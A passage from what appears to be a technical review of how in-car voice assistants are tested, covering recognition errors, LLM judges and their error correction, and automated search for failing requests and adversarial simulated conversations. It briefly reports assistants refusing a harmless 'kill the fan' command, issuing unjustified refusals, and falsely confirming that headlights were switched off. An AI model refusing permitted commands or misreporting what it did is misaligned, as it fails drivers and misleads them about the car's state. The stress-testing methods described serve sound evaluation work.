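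The experiment used a much older type of recogniser and an office instead of a car. Still, it suggests that playing cabin noise through open headphones while people record the test sentences would be an inexpensive improvement. *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) also found that training on even a small amount of speech produced in noise improved a recogniser that also reads lips. A car maker would still have to compare the predictions with recordings from real drives, using its own recogniser.

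### From a misheard word to a wrong action

Most published tests of in-car assistants start from written requests, including the DeepTest competition and Giebisch and colleagues' tests of CarExpert. Some testers add misspellings or filler words to imitate recognition errors, but these may not resemble the errors a recogniser makes at 110 km/h. If a driver asks what the "oil light" means and the recogniser returns "all lights", the assistant may find the manual's passage on headlamps and summarise it accurately. A judge given only the transcript and the answer would pass it.

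Studies that test the whole path from speech to car function show how much small recognition errors can affect the result. For *MAC-SLU*, Peng, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 real commands from Chinese cars and had a synthetic voice speak them. An answer counted as correct only if the model identified every request and every detail. All the models that interpreted the commands were trained on this collection.

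| What the model received | Character errors | Commands fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60.7% |
| Paraformer's transcript, Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 47.2% |
| Whisper's transcript, Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Sound directly, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | no transcript | 56.6% |

A character error rate of 3.6% lowered accuracy by more than 13 percentage points. If a command has ten characters and errors are independent, 31% of commands would contain at least one error. The scoring overstates the loss because it rejects "window" where the label is "car window". But Peng and colleagues added no cabin noise, so losses on the road could be larger.

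The model that takes sound directly had an advantage because it was trained on the synthetic speech and the recognisers were not. Without such training, direct models did about as well as transcript-based models of similar size.

Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026), from Rivian and Volkswagen's joint venture, made the comparison in English in *Audio2Tool*. They generated about 30,000 spoken requests, mostly for cars, using cloned voices with varied accents, and added cabin noise. The table shows how often the model chose the right functions with exactly the right settings.

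| Request | Correct text, Qwen 8B | Whisper, Qwen 8B | Whisper, Gemma 27B | Sound directly, Qwen-3-Omni-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short command | 85.6% | 78.1% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Several requests at once | 38.7% | 29.4% | 36.9% | 28.6% |
| Correction in mid-sentence | 46.8% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 24.8% |
| Another person also gives a command | not tested | 11.9% | 15.7% | 12.4% |

The direct model was best at short commands but worst at corrections, so skipping the transcript does not solve the problem. Even with perfect text, Qwen 8B was fully correct on only 10% of simple commands with a setting, such as a temperature of 72 degrees, which suggests that scores are low partly because the scoring rejects many usable answers.

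The effect of noise on such tasks is uncertain. Pahwa and colleagues report that performance fell significantly when they added noise at 15, 5 and −5 dB. Ivry, Chang and colleagues note in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) that noise changed results only modestly in *From Text to Voice* (2026), which converts two general collections of written requests into speech.

A good assistant can ask when it has not heard properly, so checking whether it chose the right function is not enough. Ivry and colleagues propose a test called TRACE that also covers these clarifying questions. The assistant attempts the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with a degraded copy, and testers follow both conversations to the end. In the paper's example, a user wants to send a package to "fifteen Oak Street", but the degraded copy has silence in place of the number. The assistant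 succeeds if it asks for the number and then places the right order. It fails if it guesses, even correctly, or if it sends the package to number fifty and later cancels. Testers also count the extra turns the user needs.

In a car, the same scoring would distinguish an assistant that asks "Did you want to avoid tolls?" from one that starts a route along the toll road and corrects it later. Ivry and colleagues illustrate the method with invented counts and have not yet measured any assistant with it. Their example also adds no noise to the user's reply, whereas a driver with the window open has to answer over the same wind noise that drowned out the first request.

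## Deciding automatically whether an assistant's answer is right

A program can check a transcript by comparing it with the script the speaker read, but there is no single correct text to compare an assistant's answer with. Hundreds of differently worded replies could all correctly explain how to fit a child seat. Experts can recognise correct answers, but at one minute per answer, one person would need about 167 hours to grade 10,000 of them, and the grading would have to be repeated for every new version of the assistant.

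Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. Giebisch and colleagues reject them because they don't capture meaning and often agree poorly with human judgement. For example, the manual has a 15-word sentence on how to switch on the standby state. CarExpert's answer repeated 14 of those words but replaced "standby" with "idle", which is a different state in a BMW. The answer is wrong despite an overlap of 93%, while a correct answer in everyday words could score far lower.

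Testers therefore use a language model as the oracle, as the DeepTest organisers did. Such an LLM judge needs the request, the answer and the information the answer should be based on.

For CarExpert, that information consists of passages retrieved from the owner's manual. For a request like "find me a cheap ramen place", an assistant instead sends the car's position and the time to a navigation service, which returns nearby places with details such as ratings and opening hours.

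### Checking CarExpert against the manual

Giebisch and colleagues split the manual of a BMW SUV into 4,914 passages. BMW experts wrote questions, each answerable from a single passage, and CarExpert answered them. For each of 103 answers, a specialist in manual quality decided whether it was consistent (it agreed with the retrieved passages and added nothing) and relevant (it addressed the question). The specialist saw some answers more than once, and a second specialist decided the cases where the first gave conflicting labels.

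The researchers compared five judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3) and five ways of prompting them. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts at its least random setting.

| Prompting method | What the judge does | Consistency | Relevance | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gives a verdict at once | 92.2% | 90.2% | 4.5 s |
| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step first | 89.3% | 92.2% | 5.5 s |
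| Self-consistency | Reasons several times and takes the most common verdict | 89.3% | 92.2% | 16.5 s |
| Personas | Plays several roles, such as fact checker and librarian, that criticise each other | 82.5% | 82.5% | 17.8 s |
| Round table | Five copies give verdicts and discuss them until they agree or run out of rounds | 90.2% | 92.2% | 23.7 s |

The direct prompt was the fastest and about as good as any other. With 103 answers, a difference of two percentage points is only two answers, and the 95% confidence interval for 92.2% runs from about 85% to 96%.

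High agreement can also come from an uneven test set. GPT-3.5 Turbo's round table agreed with the experts on consistency only 21% of the time. If 79% of the answers were consistent, a judge could get that score by rejecting every answer, or 79% by accepting every answer. Giebisch and colleagues report only agreement, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers GPT-4 caught.

The judge also received only the passages that CarExpert had retrieved, so it could not detect when the search had missed a warning elsewhere in the manual. In the DeepTest competition, by contrast, the judge received the warning itself.

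### Checking whether a restaurant fits the request

*Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (Habicht, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on restaurant recommendations. GPT-4 helped write 100 requests from drivers in Berlin and Munich, each with a cuisine, a price level and a minimum rating. For each request, it then wrote one suitable recommendation and five faulty ones, each with a single error: the wrong cuisine, price or rating, a drive of more than 15 minutes, or a restaurant that was closed at the time.

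Drivers usually leave it implied that a restaurant should be nearby and open. However, the judge's instructions stated both requirements, so the test measures whether a judge can apply them but not whether it would infer them without being told.

The study compared 13 models and six prompting methods, mostly variants of those in the CarExpert study. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and F1 is calculated with suitable recommendations as the positive class.

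| Judge and method | Suitable ones accepted (of 100) | Faulty ones accepted (of 500) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, direct | 100 | 264 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 96 | 218 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Large 2, direct | 99 | 46 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 2, three personas | 99 | 12 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 98 | 8 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 98 | 3 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1, chain of thought | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |

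The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Elaborate prompts helped some weaker models but made little difference to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which already work through a problem before answering. An evaluation cost about $0.001 with DeepSeek-V3 and $0.002 with DeepSeek-R1. It took from about 1 second for a small model with a direct prompt to 50 seconds for the largest Llama with self-consistency.

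The stronger models generally missed only price errors. When a driver asked for a "top-tier" Greek restaurant and the assistant suggested a cheap one, a judge accepted it because "top-tier" need not mean expensive. That reading is defensible, so some of these misses may be labeling errors.

### How a judge's errors distort the failure rate

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Together they determine the failure rate that a tester sees:

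observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct ones. The judge therefore reports 140 failures, or 14%, and about two thirds of them are false alarms. If engineers then halve the true error rate to 2.5%, the observed rate falls only to 12%.

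Even a very good judge overstates a low rate of wrong answers. With DeepSeek-V3's error rates from the restaurant test, a true rate of 5% would appear as 6.9%. When most answers are wrong, the judge understates the rate instead. A judge that classifies 90% of wrong answers and 90% of right answers correctly would report a true rate of 80% as 74%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, long before LLMs existed. It solves the equation for the true rate:

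true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. If the judge flagged 90 of the 100 answers that people found wrong and passed 90 of the 100 that they found correct, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If the judge flags 14% of all answers in the test, the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05, or 5%.

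The corrected figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 7 percentage points for those 200 labels and 10,000 judged answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. Most answers are correct, so errors in the specificity matter most. Labelling 190 correct answers and 10 wrong ones would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

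People could instead grade 200 random answers without a judge, with a margin of error of only 3 points. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 improves the estimate only if the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judged answers. For the judge to help at a true rate of 5%, both would have to be about 0.96. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was good enough to beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

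A judge can still reduce the work of finding failures if people check only the answers it flags. In the example, about one in three flagged answers is a real failure, compared with one in twenty in a random sample.

The correction remains valid if the labelled sample contains a larger share of failures than the test, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. A search for failures can break this assumption, because if it keeps the answers that the judge rejects, it also collects those that the judge wrongly rejects. Testers would then need to label a sample from the search itself.

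### Error rates in a Korean assistant test

*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports measured error rates for judges of in-car assistants. The researchers, from BMW and the Korean university KAIST, had people label 803 cases from Korean conversations and compared the labels with the majority vote of three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The last column below applies the formula to a true failure rate of 5%.

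| What the assistant should do | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond safely to harmful requests | 0.82 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Guide the driver through a fault | 0.83 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Use details from earlier in the conversation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Ask when a request is unclear | 0.91 | 0.50 | 52% |

The same panel would slightly overstate one skill and severely understate another, so testers need a separate correction for each criterion. The figures are rough because only 17 of the labelled responses to harmful requests were failures.

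### Blind spots that judges share

An LLM judge may miss a mistake for the same reason that the assistant made it. None of the prompting methods in the CarExpert study caught the confusion of "standby" and "idle", and Giebisch and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat the two words as synonyms. The DeepTest organisers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which achieved an F1 of 0.82 on 1,000 test cases. The same model also ran some of the assistants under test, so if it omits a warning when answering, it may also fail to flag that omission when judging.

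Several judges would help if they made different mistakes, but mostly they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. This resembles checking an answer against a passage from a manual. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors:

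effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

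Larger or more varied panels add little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by this measure. Replacing one or two strong but redundant members of a small panel raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.5 votes and reports that changing the model family or prompt style does not remove the shared errors.

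The in-car results are consistent with this. In the CarExpert study, a round table of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts on consistency 83% of the time, compared with 90% for five copies of GPT-4. Discussion can also spread a mistake. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo rejected a restaurant because its price level was "high" and the driver had asked for "premium elite", and the other two judges adopted its verdict. In Jeong and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.1 on its own agreed with people more often than the panel did on six of nine conversation criteria, though often by only a few cases.

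Kohli does cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli attributes the conflict to the choice of baseline, since a panel usually beats its average member but not its best one. A car maker that has labelled enough answers to identify the best judge may therefore gain little from adding others.

### Style and artificial errors

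Lee and colleagues note that the length and style of an answer may also influence a judge. If a judge passes long answers more readily, a wordier new version of the assistant will seem to have improved, although a driver needs a short reply. A correction based on the old version's answers would not remove this bias. Testers could measure the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, but neither of the two BMW studies from 2025 did so.

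Artificial errors can make a judge look better than it is. Every faulty restaurant suggestion in Habicht and colleagues' test had exactly one wrong detail, of a kind listed in the judge's instructions. Real mistakes can be stranger, such as CarExpert's claim that a lane-change warning light calls for immediate braking. The best judge scored 0.99 on the artificial errors, while agreement on CarExpert's real answers reached at most about 93%. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the type of error. Experts also had to correct about 30% of the 600 recommendations in the artificial data.

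### Leaving the simple checks to code

Ordinary code can check requirements that follow a fixed rule. Korean verb endings show how polite a sentence is, and a car maker may want its assistant to keep to one level. The language models used as judges in Jeong and colleagues' study often confused the two polite levels. The researchers therefore added a program that checks each sentence's ending and rejects the answer if any ending is at the wrong level. The language model judges only the answers that pass. Average agreement with people across eight judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and from 0.56 to 0.97 for the most formal level.

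This is the largest improvement any of these studies reports for a remedy, but it applies to a property that code can read directly from the text. Code can also check restaurant recommendations, because the driving time, rating and opening hours are already separate fields. One round table accepted a restaurant that had closed at 20:00 for a request made at 20:40, and comparing the two times would have caught the error. For the standby error, a program could check that every function named in the answer also appears in the retrieved passage. Code cannot decide whether "top-tier" means expensive, and if a language model must first extract the fields from free text, it may extract them wrongly.

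### Auditing with people

Any correction requires human labels, and better judges reduce the number needed only to a limited extent. Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Human graders also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes distort the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a human grader rejects all 50 but also rejects 50 correct ones. A perfect judge would reject only half of the grader's 100 rejected answers, so its sensitivity would appear to be 0.5. Testers can correct for this too if they know the grader's error rates and the grader and judge err independently.

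For some criteria, people disagree about what is right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Jeong and colleagues' annotators reached 0.82 on responses to harmful requests but only 0.33 on whether the assistant should have asked a clarifying question. The panel rejected 18 responses that people had accepted for asking a suitable question or making a helpful suggestion, and the annotators had disagreed among themselves on 15 of these. Clearer definitions can help. After a first round of labelling, the researchers traced 696 disagreements to ambiguous criteria, discarded the affected cases and rewrote the guidelines before labelling more. In Negi, Sorokin and colleagues' *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with 12 human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.68 against 0.65), so those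 labels would be of little use for identifying a more accurate judge.

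## Searching for requests and conversations that make an assistant fail

With an automatic judge, a program can test an assistant on thousands of requests without a person reading every answer, but it still has to find requests that cause failures. A search over simulated faces can turn a head by one degree, but there is no equally simple way to change a sentence slightly.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by searching over descriptions of requests instead of the sentences themselves. The STELLAR test generator picks a description, has a language model write a matching sentence, sends the sentence to the assistant and scores the reply. A genetic algorithm then recombines the descriptions that led to the worst replies. The loop resembles the search over rendered faces, with a language model in place of the simulator.

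### Describing a request by its features

STELLAR uses three groups of features. For an assistant that recommends places to drivers, the content features include the type of place, the cuisine, the minimum rating and the payment method. The style features set how polite, slangy, commanding or indirect the driver sounds. The disturbance features leave out words, add fillers such as "hm", or swap a word for one that sounds the same, to roughly imitate speech and recognition errors.

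The 13 features allow 11,664,000 combinations. At 5 seconds per test, trying them all would take 675 days. Each search of the navigation assistants lasted three hours and covered about 1,000 tests, or roughly one in 12,000 combinations.

STELLAR converts each value into a number so that the genetic algorithm can work with it. Ratings have an order, so they become fractions. For example, if the options are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25. Types of place have no order, so the algorithm treats their numbers only as labels. Otherwise it might treat a bar as halfway between a hospital and a restaurant. Fixed rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a hospital.

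GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes the request in at most 12 words. For a polite driver who wants an Italian bar with a rating of 4, it wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Two experts checked 50 such requests and on average found 93.5% of them valid, so about one test in 15 may start from an invalid request.

### One crossover

Suppose that requests A and B below both received poor replies. The algorithm makes two new descriptions by swapping their cuisines:

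| Description | Place | Cuisine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | restaurant | Italian | 4 |
| Parent B | bar | German | 5 |
| Child C | restaurant | German | 4 |
| Child D | bar | Italian | 5 |

Mutation may then turn the restaurant in C into a bakery. GPT-4o-mini writes a sentence for each child, and the assistant answers. If the reply to D is worse than the reply to C, D is more likely to become a parent in the next round. The population has 20 requests, and STELLAR removes any request that is worded almost the same as another.

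The search uses NSGA-II, the algorithm that cannot cope with 27 key-points. It suits this task because each reply has only two scores.

### What counts as a failure

For the first score, GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge and rates three qualities of the reply, which STELLAR converts to a scale from 0 to 1:

reply score = 0.55 × relevance + 0.30 × directness + 0.15 × follow-up

Follow-up means the assistant offers a next step, such as starting the route. The weights come from ratings by ten people at BMW. The second score compares the places the assistant returned with what the driver asked for. The type of place counts twice, and every other condition counts once. A test fails if either score is below 0.75.

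Under this definition, a relevant reply that is slightly wordy and offers no next step fails even if its recommendation is perfect, because it scores 0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70. A wrong recommendation, however, may pass. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant with a minimum rating, and the assistant suggests a well-rated Chinese one. The reply loses at most one of four points for the wrong cuisine. If STELLAR divides by the total weight, the second score is at least 0.75 and the test passes, unless the judge marks the reply down as irrelevant.

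The judge adds errors of its own, since GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of only 0.71 against human ratings of navigation replies.

### What the search found

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random requests, with a method that systematically covers combinations of four features, and, for harmful requests, with the existing tool ASTRAL. STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as these baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average. The navigation assistant failed on 24% of STELLAR's requests when it used GPT-5-Chat and on 39% when it used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. The rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were in between. When the researchers asked the models directly for harmful content, GPT-5-Chat failed 27% of the time and Mistral 7B failed 80% of the time.

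They also tested a BMW assistant running on GPT-5-Chat and sorted its failures into nine types. A BMW tester with seven years of experience considered all nine realistic, and two were new to him. In one, a disturbed request made the assistant look for "ae supermarket". In the other, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions about applying a payment filter. In a third type, which the tester had seen only in other forms, a single German word made the assistant switch languages and find nothing. These examples are probably more useful to BMW's engineers than the failure count, which also includes calls to the assistant's server that might have failed whatever the driver had said.

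### Why the search repeats itself

Suppose an assistant cannot filter places by contactless payment. The first request that mentions it gets a bad reply and becomes a parent, and many of its children also mention contactless payment and fail. After a few rounds, such requests may make up most of the population. They all fail for the same reason, so an engineer who receives 200 of them learns about only one fault. Removing near-duplicates does not help, because the requests differ in cuisine, politeness and rating.

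Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, therefore present STELLAR-D, which also rewards requests for being unlike earlier failures. It keeps an archive of failing requests and turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The diversity score of a new request is its distance from the nearest one in the archive:

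diversity = smallest distance between the new request and any archived failure

Suppose the archive contains a request for an Italian bar that accepts contactless payment and one for a hotel with parking. A new failing request for an Italian cafe with contactless payment might be at distance 0.1 from the first and 0.6 from the second. Its diversity is the distance to the nearest archived request, 0.1. A failure is added only if its diversity is above 0.2, so this one is not. A failing request for a museum, at distances 0.5 and 0.4, has a diversity of 0.4 and is added.

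STELLAR-D also regularly replaces the least useful requests in the population with random ones, which prevents one family of requests from dominating it. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each free place and chooses the one furthest from the archive.

The distance measures differences between requests, not between faults. A request for a museum and one for a bakery count as diverse even if both fail because of the same broken payment filter.

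### Fewer failures of more kinds

The study covers five systems: language models answering harmful requests, two navigation assistants and two assistants that operate functions of the car. Sorokin and colleagues report more than a million tests, but their figures of about 900 tests per run and 48 days of running time give only about 520,000 at two hours per run.

To measure variety, they pooled the failures from all methods and grouped similar ones by the embeddings of the request and the reply. Each cell below gives the average number of failures a method found in two hours, followed by the share of these groups it reached.

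| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) | 77 (65%) |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car functions, open-source | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 25 (54%) |

On BMW's navigation assistant, STELLAR-DS found a quarter fewer failures than STELLAR but reached slightly more groups. Across all five systems, it reached 78% of the groups on average, compared with 72% for STELLAR. Random testing also reached 78%, matching STELLAR-DS in variety, but it found fewer failures.

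To compare variety, the researchers used samples of equal size. If random testing found 50 failures and STELLAR found 136, they drew 50 of STELLAR's failures and counted the groups among those. This is fair if an engineer has time to read only 50. An engineer who can sort all 136 automatically may find as many kinds of failure with STELLAR as with the diversified search, or more, but the table doesn't show whether this is so.

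The fifth system, BMW's prototype for operating the car, shows the limits of guided search. Every method reached about 95% of the groups, and for two of the three language models, guided search did not find significantly more failures than the unguided methods. Guided search can improve little when random requests already cause many failures of most kinds.

The number of failures depends on the application as well as the language model. In the open-source navigation assistant, STELLAR found an average of 209 failures with GPT-5 and 47 with GPT-4o. In BMW's car-function prototype, random requests caused 32 failures with GPT-5 and 281 with GPT-4o. A car maker that changes its assistant's model therefore has to test the whole assistant again, because results with the same model in another application do not reliably predict the outcome. The in-car tests also covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro and, for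 the BMW systems, Kimi-K2-Thinking.

### When the test is wrong

Commands to the car are easier to check than recommendations. Each test specifies the state of the windows, lights, heating and seats before the request and the state the driver wants afterwards. These settings have about 1.87 billion possible combinations. A program can compare the car's final state with the desired one, including parts that should not have changed.

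Together with a BMW expert, Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures of the GPT-5 version of the car-function prototype into six types. The most common was carrying out only part of a request. When a driver asked it to turn off two lights and set the front left seat heating to low, the assistant changed only the seat heating. The rarest was refusing a harmless command. When a driver asked it to "kill the fan", the assistant replied that it could not answer, probably because a safety filter reacted to the word "kill". In a more dangerous case, it said the headlights were off when their state had not changed, which a driver might not notice in daylight.

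Some of the published examples look like faults in the tests. One request was to "turn" the headlights and two reading lights, without specifying on or off. The assistant left them off and failed because the target state was on, which could not be inferred from the request. In another case, the driver asked the assistant to "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and it asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C. The study classifies this as an unnecessary question, although taking the request literally would have made the cabin freezing.

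In a third example, an assistant closed the windows without being asked. The study also uses the same reply as an example of a false confirmation, but there the request is longer and the driver complains that the windows are all wide open. If both examples come from one test, the driver wanted the windows closed.

These problems arise because the expected result comes from the description, while the assistant receives only the sentence. The researchers found 96% of the generated commands valid in preliminary tests, but a search for failures tends to collect the invalid ones. A second person or model could read each failing sentence without the description and write down what the driver seems to want. Testers could then discard the cases where this interpretation differs from the target.

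### A competition to find missing warnings

The 2026 DeepTest competition compared ways of generating questions about a car that an assistant would answer without a relevant safety warning from the manual. Nine teams registered and four submitted a tool. The organisers tested an open-source assistant and a BMW assistant, each with two manuals and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-Chat. Each tool had six two-hour runs for every combination. Requests had to be in English and contain fewer than 25 words.

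ATLAS, from the university PUC-Rio, targets warnings it has not yet explored and adds filler words to its requests or drops words from them. Exida's tool generates a situation, then a reason to consult the manual, and finally a question. Warnless, from University College London, returns more often to warnings the assistant has already missed. CRISP, from BMW in the Netherlands, combines ready-made phrases with risky conditions such as icy roads. As a baseline, a language model wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings.

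The overall score is the plain average of three measures: the share of warnings that the assistant missed at least once, the share of requests that failed, and the share of groups of similar failures that the tool reached. The middle columns below are averages over the eight combinations of assistant, manual and model.

| Tool | Warnings missed | Requests that failed | Groups reached | Overall score |
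|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 54% | 42% | 83% | 0.59 |
| Exida | 36% | 57% | 79% | 0.57 |
| Warnless | 42% | 43% | 81% | 0.55 |
| Random | 41% | 28% | 85% | 0.51 |
| CRISP | 38% | 28% | 67% | 0.44 |

The overall score hides large differences between the methods on individual measures. Exida's requests made the assistant fail most often but exposed the smallest share of warnings. Random questions exposed more warnings than Exida's requests and reached slightly more groups than ATLAS. ATLAS is clearly best only at exposing different warnings, but this is arguably what matters most to a car maker, since each missed warning is a separate hazard.

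The ranking also depends on the weights. If the failure rate counted double, Exida would move ahead of ATLAS, by 0.57 to 0.56. The call for entries, ICSE's *DeepTest 2026* (2026), listed the number and diversity of ignored warnings and the diversity of the requests as examples of ranking criteria, but did not mention the failure rate. Without the failure rate, ATLAS would score 0.69 and random questions would come second with 0.63.

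The score also leaves out the number of failures. CRISP found 898, more than any other tool, even though its failure rate was tied for the lowest, so it must have tried far more requests in the same time. Running so many tests could be an advantage if each takes few resources to run, but a burden if people have to check the results.

A newer language model helped only one of the two assistants. With GPT-4o-mini, ATLAS showed that BMW's assistant could miss 57% of the warnings in one manual and 60% in the other. With GPT-5-Chat, these shares fell to 33% and 32%. For the open-source assistant, they were 61% and 64% with either model. The ranking of the test methods also changed. On BMW's assistant with GPT-5-Chat and the first manual, CRISP came first with 0.51 and ATLAS second with 0.43. Such changes support Sorokin and colleagues' conclusion that testers should use several methods.

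### Conversations with a simulated driver

Each of these tests sends a single request. According to Jeong and colleagues, current models all score near the maximum on understanding single requests, so the scores hardly distinguish them. The models differ more in longer conversations, especially in asking for clarification and offering help.

An assistant can pass a test that asks only for the way to Marienplatz, a square in Munich, but fail in a longer conversation. In one example, a driver asks for a route there without toll roads, and the assistant suggests the A9 motorway without mentioning tolls. It keeps suggesting the A9 when the driver asks to avoid motorways as well, and later when the driver asks for a scenic route through a park. After eight exchanges, it has met one of the driver's nine wishes, which was to find a pharmacy.

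Negi and colleagues automated such conversations to test a car maker's prototype. DeepSeek-V3 plays the driver. It receives an opening goal, a place, a date and a time, and splits the goal into separate targets, such as reaching the square and avoiding tolls. After every reply, the judge, GPT-5-mini, records any failures and updates the list of targets. The simulated driver then chooses one of five strategies for the next remark:

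| Strategy | What the simulated driver does | Intended failure |
|---|---|---|
| Context confusion | Changes the subject and later returns to it | Forgetting earlier details |
| Ambiguity injection | Asks for something that could mean several things | Leaving the meaning unresolved |
| Constraint stacking | Adds conditions bit by bit | Missing a condition |
| Safety probe | Asks for something dangerous or distracting | Going along with it |
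| Planning challenge | Asks for at least three stops in little time | Producing a poor plan |

Once a strategy has produced its intended failure, the program drops it for the rest of the conversation and tries the others. Within a single conversation, this serves the same purpose as the archive in STELLAR-D. The program also limits repeated use of the same strategy, because a real driver would be unlikely to ask for something dangerous five times in a row.

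At the end, the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for following instructions, handling context, planning and safety. The program halves these points and averages them with the share of targets that the assistant met. A conversation fails if the result is below 0.75. An assistant that gets 0 for safety but full marks for everything else scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the conversation passes. A car maker would need a separate rule that fails any conversation with a serious safety violation.

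### From 19% to 83%

The researchers ran the prototype with six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-V3, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3-14B. Several of these are much older than the models now available. Without the strategies, 19.2% of 5,655 conversations failed, compared with 82.7% of 2,895 conversations with them.

Besides their strategies, the simulated drivers differed in personality and conversation length. The baseline driver was neutral and had at most 8 exchanges, while the guided driver was either polite or impatient and had at most 8 or 10. More exchanges give the assistant more chances to fail, but this probably explains little of the gap. If each exchange carried the same risk of failure, a failure rate of 19.2% over 8 exchanges would rise to about 23% over 10. The effect of the personalities is unknown. A baseline with the same personalities and conversation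 lengths would have isolated the effect of the strategies.

Guided conversations also took longer, so fewer fitted into the same four hours, and a tester with fixed time would gain less than the two percentages suggest. After removing near-duplicates, Negi and colleagues counted 2,394 failing conversations with the strategies and 1,084 without, a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.3.

The largest change was in poor planning, which occurred in 62.3% of the guided conversations and 0.6% of the others, mainly because the baseline driver seldom asked for anything so complicated. Some of the requested plans may be impossible. For example, there may be no route that leaves time for three stops before eight o'clock. A low score would then be weak evidence of a fault in the assistant, unless the assistant also failed to point out the problem.

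The safety probes increased violations from 2.5% to 26.7% of conversations, but their most common result, at 48.1%, was an unintended one, a reply that the judge labelled an unjustified refusal. Refusing a dangerous request is often right, so people should check a sample of these labels.

The clustering measure showed no evidence that the strategies reached more kinds of failure. Guided conversations covered 96.9% of the groups and the others 99.0%, but the clustering found only two to four groups per model, too few to show much difference. Guided conversations were more varied by the judge's labels, with about three times as many types of failure in each.

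### What the rates mean for ordinary drivers

The simulated driver was trying to make the assistant fail, so 82.7%, like the key-point search result, does not estimate how often the assistant would fail in ordinary use. The 19.2% figure does not either, because it depends on the goals the researchers wrote and where they set the pass mark. The assistant missed at least one condition in 44.4% of the baseline conversations, but most of these still passed.

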